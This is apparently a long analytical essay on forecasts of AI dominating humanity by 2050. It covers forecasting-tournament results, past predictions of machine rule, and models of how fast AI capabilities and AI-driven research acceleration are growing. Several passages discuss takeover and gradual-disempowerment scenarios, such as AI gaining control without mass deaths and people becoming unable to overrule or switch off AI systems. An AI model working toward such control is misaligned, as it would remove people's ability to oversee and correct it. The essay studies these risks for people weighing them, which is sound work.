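The panel thinks a smaller disaster is much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035.

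Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. One plane crash caused by faulty AI could kill the 50 people needed here, whereas an AI catastrophe would have to kill about 800 million. Forecasters can therefore consistently give a 62% chance to AI causing 50 deaths and a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe.

Such an event could make domination less likely if it led governments to act. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models, but it shows that a government can limit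 access to leading models at short notice. It is weaker evidence about the 2040s, when people may depend on such systems far more.

### Authoritarian states and the rise of humans

Two of the panel's other questions are more directly about power. One was about how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. China and Russia are now, and the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Four or more would mean that at least two of the other eight had become authoritarian. Those who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

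This is only indirect evidence about power concentration through AI, because a democracy could become authoritarian in a world with advanced AI for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a recession.

The other question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The panel estimated what level AI would reach by 2040. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 8.5% for level 10.

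Both groups expected higher levels than they had in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times, and found that the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' most common first choice rose from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 nine months later.

The scale ranks the size of AI's effect, regardless of who makes the decisions. An 11% chance that AI will matter as much as the rise of humans is therefore not an 11% chance of domination, even though the rise of humans put people in charge of wolves and chimpanzees. AI that ended disease and poverty on people's instructions might reach level 10, while AI in a country whose officials had gradually stopped overruling their software might look like level 8.

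None of these panel questions measures domination, so a forecaster who expects it could give the same answers as one who expects AI to remain a tool. For example, a forecaster might be sure that from 2045 AI will make every important decision, kindly and competently, while elections continue as usual. That forecaster could still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0%, predict no new authoritarian states and agree with the 58% of experts who think AI will make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years.

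A reader of Hadshar's post noticed the same gap in the 2022 tournament and asked what the forecasters would have said about a permanent loss of control. Someone from the institute, who hadn't been there when the questions were set, guessed that the organisers chose extinction and catastrophe because they are easier to define. The forecast for loss of control could easily have been higher than the other two, because AI could take control without killing 10% of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. The reader had expected it to fall between them. The institute asked about a wider range of outcomes in its 2023 study of the worried and sceptical camps, but only 22 people took part.

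### Prediction platforms and AI forecasters

Metaculus, one of the best-known prediction platforms, lets anyone forecast an event. Its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggests that Metaculus is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk, which may be why its estimates were so much higher than the superforecasters'.

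Alexander also combined several Metaculus questions to work out what its users expected from superintelligence. Most seemed to expect it to arrive without a giant catastrophe, but they saw a much higher chance that things would go vaguely wrong and leave a society that was bad to live in. This is closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in the tournament, though a bad society could also have human rulers. Alexander had to make assumptions to get this second result, and he warned readers not to take it too seriously.

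Forecasting platforms have a good record on questions that can be settled. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million such questions on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so the study is limited evidence about forecasts for 2050. Incentives are also much weaker over decades. Someone who bets on an AI takeover in the 2040s has to leave the money untouched for twenty years and may not be able to collect the winnings if the takeover happens.

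In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander complains that forecasting platforms cover only a few general-interest questions and that disputes over the exact criteria can make the answers misleading. Criteria for AI domination by 2050 would be particularly hard to write. "AI holds most of the world's wealth" would not cover governments that obey their AI advisers. "Humans no longer govern" would be false as long as a parliament still met, even if AI controlled its decisions.

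AI systems can now forecast too, and they can answer far more questions than a human panel. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. It reports that their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the human experts' figure. The forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute also asks the models about "AI-enabled human disempowerment", which is much closer to domination than a death toll is.

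The models' forecasts deserve some weight, because by July 2026 the best of them had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. But models learn from what people have written, including a great deal about AI catastrophe, so their 6% may partly reflect human opinion. Alexander thinks researchers still need to find out how well the models' skill carries over to less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts. Also, nobody can score a forecast for 2050 for another 24 years.

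## How well past long-range forecasts have done

If one person gives AI domination by 2050 a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, only a very long record of forecasts could in principle show whom to trust. If each had given that same probability to 20 other events, all about 25 years away, and none had happened, the result would favour the lower number by only about two to one. This is because the chance of seeing no events is 82% if each had a 1% chance and 36% if each had a 5% chance. If none of 100 such events had happened, the ratio would be about sixty to one.

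Nobody whose forecasts are quoted in this debate has a record like that. The available evidence consists of old predictions, a few studies of long-range forecasting, and newer forecasts that covered only a few years.

### Early forecasts of machine rule

The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control "at some stage". He gave no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong. He had made a more precise forecast in a 1950 paper, predicting that by about 2000 a computer with roughly a billion bits of memory would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. He was about right on memory, which ordinary computers had by 2000, but software couldn't fool questioners that often until the 2020s. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that questioners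 took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". They were not by 1985, and they still are not. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and the end of the human era soon afterwards. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, by 2038.

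The inventor Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast, a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, also can't be judged yet. He means that human and artificial intelligence will merge, so he could be right without AI ruling over anyone. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the argument behind his date, which is that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but a faster-growing one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. A much older extrapolation, by the American historian Henry Adams, did worse. He started from how fast coal output doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

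Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at Reading University in England, came closest to predicting domination by 2050. According to the publisher's description of Warwick (1997), *March of the Machines*, he had built robots with the brain power of a wasp, and robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. Andrew (1999) reviewed a later, retitled edition and called it only slightly revised. That edition has a chapter called "In the Year 2050", part of which Finney (1999) reproduces in an online discussion. In the excerpt, machines keep many humans as labourers because humans can follow simple orders and climb into awkwardly shaped places.

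Warwick wasn't consistent about the date. Marshall, who interviewed him for the magazine *Computing*, reported that humans could be at the mercy of computers by 2050. But The Independent reported that he said machines could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century, and that a computer matching some human thinking abilities was up to fifty years away. Robots did not equal humans by 2007. The 2050 forecast can't be judged yet, and a prediction that something "could" happen is hard to prove wrong.

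His reasons have lasted better than his dates. A forecaster can have a reasonable argument that something will happen but no good way of working out when. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), he argued that people dominate other animals because of intelligence rather than strength, that armies would have to let machines decide because the enemy's machines would be faster, and that people couldn't switch off a network they had come to depend on. Carlsmith, and Kulveit and colleagues, make more careful versions of these arguments today.

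The missed dates are a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently names a year. They are much weaker evidence that machines will never rule, because predictions of an event can fail for years before it happens, as predictions of powered flight did before 1903.

### Studies of long-range forecasting

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at such predictions systematically in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They collected 257 published predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever the forecaster was writing. Experts' dates looked much like non-experts' dates, and also much like the dates that had already passed. A prediction 20 years ahead is convenient for the person making it, since it is close enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will check it soon.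 (An expert who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in the mid-2040s fits the old pattern perfectly, which doesn't make the expert wrong.)

Published predictions seldom come with probabilities, and they are a biased sample because people who expect nothing to happen rarely write a book about it. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* to learn how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead tend to be. He concluded that the exercises could teach him little, because many forecasts were too vague to judge, most had no stated probability, and it was often unclear how hard anyone had tried. Hardly anyone has made 25-year forecasts that could be scored, so the historical record doesn't show that forecasting that far ahead is impossible.

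In 2023, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, and his colleagues published a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the short run, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders. The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, and found that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the specialists' advantage.

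The study by Tetlock and his colleagues is probably the best evidence that some 25-year forecasts are worth having. But they chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and most countries never try. Someone who said in 1997 that most things would stay the same would have done well, whereas the question about AI is whether something without precedent will happen.

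Fisher and Severini doubt that technical expertise helps much with such a question. They argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology has changed history and whether past trends will continue, and that AI researchers have no special training in either. Their argument fits what Armstrong and Sotala found, but it applies better to forecasts for 2050 than to forecasts for the next few years, where knowing the technology should help.

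### The questions settled from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a better record over a shorter period, because the institute can score its forecasts. By mid-2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, apparently counting each date as a separate question. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

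| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. But this is based on only four questions, and the same improvement in language models affected all of them, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones.

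The experts also weren't more accurate in general. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. One explanation for both results is that specialists tend to expect fast change in their own field, which happened in AI but not in hydrogen. If so, the experts' more accurate forecasts about AI don't show that they understood it better than the superforecasters did.

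Both groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. A typical member of the public would have ranked around the 3rd percentile among participants.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The questions suited these rules, since many were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The rules are also not much help in forecasting whether AI will dominate humanity, because assuming no change would have missed every past revolution, and nobody has measured a trend in AI's power that could be extended to 2050.

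The institute then sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. So the results support neither the argument that superforecasters' tiny risk estimates should be believed because superforecasters are the most accurate, nor the argument that the worried experts should be believed about extinction because they understood AI better.

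More results will come in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Forecasters had a chance to correct themselves in 2025, but most didn't revise their forecasts enough. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025 the experts on LEAP estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more and a quarter gave 10% or less.

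The optimists pointed to AI's olympiad results and to a statement in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. The pessimists answered that gifted teenagers can solve olympiad questions in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many also noted that the base rate was low, with one problem solved in 25 years. Some thought language models could never solve one and that researchers would first need a new kind of AI.

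On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it, by a significant margin, the most important proof by AI so far. OpenAI had its model work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems at once. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

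Even then, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that such a proof might come in 2050.

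The 2025 question is still open and could resolve "no" for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute must accept the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. It took seven years to accept the only previous solution. Mayland gave a 40% probability for 2030 and thought this rule might explain why others' forecasts were so much lower.

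That rule probably explains only part of this. It would also have required a solution by the end of 2025 for a "yes" by 2027, so anyone applying it should have put the chance for 2027 near zero, as Mayland did with 2%. The median expert said 10%, which suggests that many experts were forecasting when the problem would be solved, not when the solution would satisfy the rule. AI researchers had expected even slower progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

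Many recent AI forecasts have missed in the same direction, by being too low. That is more concerning than a single event happening after forecasters gave it a 20% chance, since one in five such events should happen. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that can take a specialist days. Todd reports that AI had scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

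Todd was on the panel and made the same mistake. He explained that progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he made a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. Although a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, the score has doubled, and two or three more doublings would make it respectable.

Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have a different record. Most panellists expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd says that they were right. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions by September 2026, and four had failed. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their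 prominence are a poor sample, and Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also chose which forecasts to score. Still, both sets of results fit a pattern in which people have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests but, at least in some well-known cases, overestimated how soon it would change the wider world.

### Whether underestimating AI means underestimating the danger

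Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the recent surprises are a warning about danger as well as speed. Williams quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. A simpler version of this argument relies on the LEAP experts' forecasts rather than any one theorem. They thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress by 2030 as with slow progress. If they have underestimated the chance of rapid progress, then by their own reasoning they have also underestimated the risk.

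The opposite answer is that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so AI can practise on millions of attempts and learn which ones worked, but there is no comparable check for running a ministry or winning a war. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. When Mayland made his forecast, he had in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. By that reasoning, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that AI could keep a power station running without human help.

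Anyone who already expected very capable AI by 2050 also has less to revise after the surprise than the headlines suggest. The imaginary forecaster whose three steps multiplied to 12% gave an 80% chance that capable enough systems would exist by then. Raising that to 100% would raise the total only to 15%.

But that calculation wrongly keeps the forecaster's probability that such systems will then hold real authority at 30%. If capable systems arrive in 2032 instead of 2045, companies and governments will have eighteen years instead of five to hand over decisions before 2050. A forecaster who raised the 30% to 50% for that reason would get 25%. The second forecaster in that example, who doubted that AI would get lasting power at all, would still be at 1% after becoming certain about capability.

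So if people thought AI was unlikely to dominate humanity by 2050 because it would progress too slowly, the recent record is a good reason to raise their estimates. It is a much weaker reason for people who expect humans to keep control of very capable systems, since none of the forecasts resolved so far tested that.

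## Models of how fast AI capabilities will grow

Researchers can choose something measurable, estimate how fast it is growing and work out when it will reach a level that matters, instead of asking people for a date. They have done this with the computing power used to train AI, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and the speed-up that AI gives its own developers. The resulting dates still depend on judgement, but readers can see where the researchers used it.

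### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when developers could afford that much. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. A human brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution did roughly 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain. She also projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

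The lowest and highest of these anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the median depended heavily on how she weighted them. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI good at programming could speed up AI research before it could do everything else. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test these models as rigorously as climate models are tested. A more basic problem is that being able to afford enough computation doesn't guarantee that anyone will know how to build advanced AI with it.

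### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures AI's abilities more directly. Skilled people complete a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A horizon of 27 hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

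Horizons used to double about every seven months, which multiplies them by about 3.3 a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months by November 2026, which multiplies horizons by about ten a year. It also found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

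A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is a little over six doublings from 27 hours. AI would reach that level in autumn 2028 at the current pace, or in mid-2030 at the older pace.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be misleading if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

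The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length varies, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

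### Tidy tasks and real work

Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. At an 80% success rate, his estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the figure OpenAI had published about its own work and 41 times Google's.

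These findings aren't directly comparable, since Redwood used a 50% success rate and Naam relied on horizons that people had inferred from another index. But whether the gap is growing matters a lot. If horizons on real work always lagged by a factor of 33, or about five doublings, the delay would be only 18 months. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. If horizons on real work doubled only once a year, going from one hour to 2,000 hours would take eleven years.

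Some work has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics and cautioned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. Running a government involves a lot of work that is hard to check this way, so time horizons probably exaggerate how soon AI could do it well.

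### The uplift calculation

Extrapolating a trend doesn't explicitly account for AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, built its AI Futures Model to include this effect. In August 2026 the model began to rely mostly on "uplift", which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

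The group also published a version simple enough to work out by hand. It tracks the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made engineers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months.

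The table shows what happens if one of Kokotajlo's estimates changes and the other two stay the same, counting from August 2026.

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Coding automated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo's three estimates** | **4.2** | **21** | **May 2028** |
| Current uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
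| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Automation needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Automation needs an uplift of 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, while 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of a range from METR's study of programmers. METR thought this range was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff survey's figure is probably too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and wording, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

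None of these changes alone moves the date past 2030. Combining a current uplift of 1.2, a doubling time of 10 months and a threshold of 100 moves it only to early 2034. For the date to be as late as 2050, the gain would have to double only once every five and a half years. Whether the threshold is reached by 2050 therefore depends much less on the exact inputs than on whether the gain keeps doubling.

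### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

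Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

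Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. The acceleration is also harder to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they could be read as showing one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change of pace.

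Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. She now works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and AI has so far sped up only the improvement of algorithms. If each accounts for half of normal progress, doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

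Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, tripling the output requires nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at four to nine times. She then raises it to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

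The agreement is striking, but self-reports are not very reliable, and Cotra's equal split between work and experiments is a simplification. If experiments matter more than she assumes, AI would have to help researchers even more to double the pace. If it had to help enough, it would be more plausible that METR's estimate was too high or that something other than AI was responsible for the faster pace.

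### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that new data led him to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and he lowered the time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

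METR's assessment then led to a bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

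They used several methods to reach this estimate. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7. The agreement between these methods adds less support than it seems to, because most of them rely on Anthropic's recent pace or on what its staff report. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and couldn't establish why their model had been so wrong. Because it needed such a large correction within three months, it may need another, in either direction.

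These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues hope this assumption is wrong, because they want the industry to pause. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 30% chance that governments or companies slow it enough to prevent that. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

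### Why growth might slow

Exponential growth usually needs inputs that also grow exponentially, and those can run out. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and each year's cost 2.5 times as much as the last, a run ten years later would cost about $9.5 trillion, nearly a third of annual US economic output. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, but thought AI doing research could offset this.

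Part of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. They could do this quickly because it had taken up only a small share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, spending on it can only grow about as fast as the total budget. For this reason, the online post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026.

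The need for data and experiments could also limit progress. In a hospital, for example, the results of a decision may take months to appear, so AI could learn from them only slowly. A thousand AI researchers with new ideas would still have to wait for computers to test them on.

Ege Erdil made the best-known argument for longer timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which Epoch AI published in April 2025. He doubts that AI could greatly accelerate its own progress through better software alone, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the computing power for those has to grow too. He also thinks that AI's success at subjects like mathematics misleads people. In his view, machines can easily overtake humans at mathematics because evolution never optimised us for it, but perception, movement and acting sensibly in a changing environment are harder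 to match because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

In an interview that month he also argued that AI had historically gained roughly one major new ability, such as fluent language, for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He said this growth in compute would have to slow after perhaps another thousandfold increase, because AI would be using too much of the world's money and energy. If AI still lacked several major abilities by then, they would take much longer to arrive.

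In November 2023, Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo compared their forecasts of how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Erdil's median was 40 years, Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's 4. By 2025, Erdil's forecast was around 2045.

Later events support parts of his argument. The 2026 proofs were in mathematics, where he expected AI to do well, and AI's weakness at designing useful tests fits his view that important abilities are still missing. METR's assessment is evidence against his view of research, because progress at Anthropic accelerated more than growth in computing power could explain. But the assessment covered about a year of progress on well-specified tasks, and he could be right that experiments will become the limit later. His date of 2045 still falls before 2050, but it leaves AI only five years to gain power by then.

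### Agreement about speed, disagreement about consequences

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on whether AI that could do research would triple the pace of AI progress. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

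The organisers then asked participants to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%, so most of the disagreement about speed disappeared. Neither group thought that beating people at day-long research tasks would mean much, since many participants already expected AI to do that by 2027.

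The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about what fast progress would do to the world. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts gave each event a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters put each below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher answers when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. Superforecasters cited physical obstacles and human intervention. The exact figures mean little with only 18 participants, but the pattern matches the 2023 study of worried and sceptical forecasters, who agreed about AI's capabilities but not about its power.

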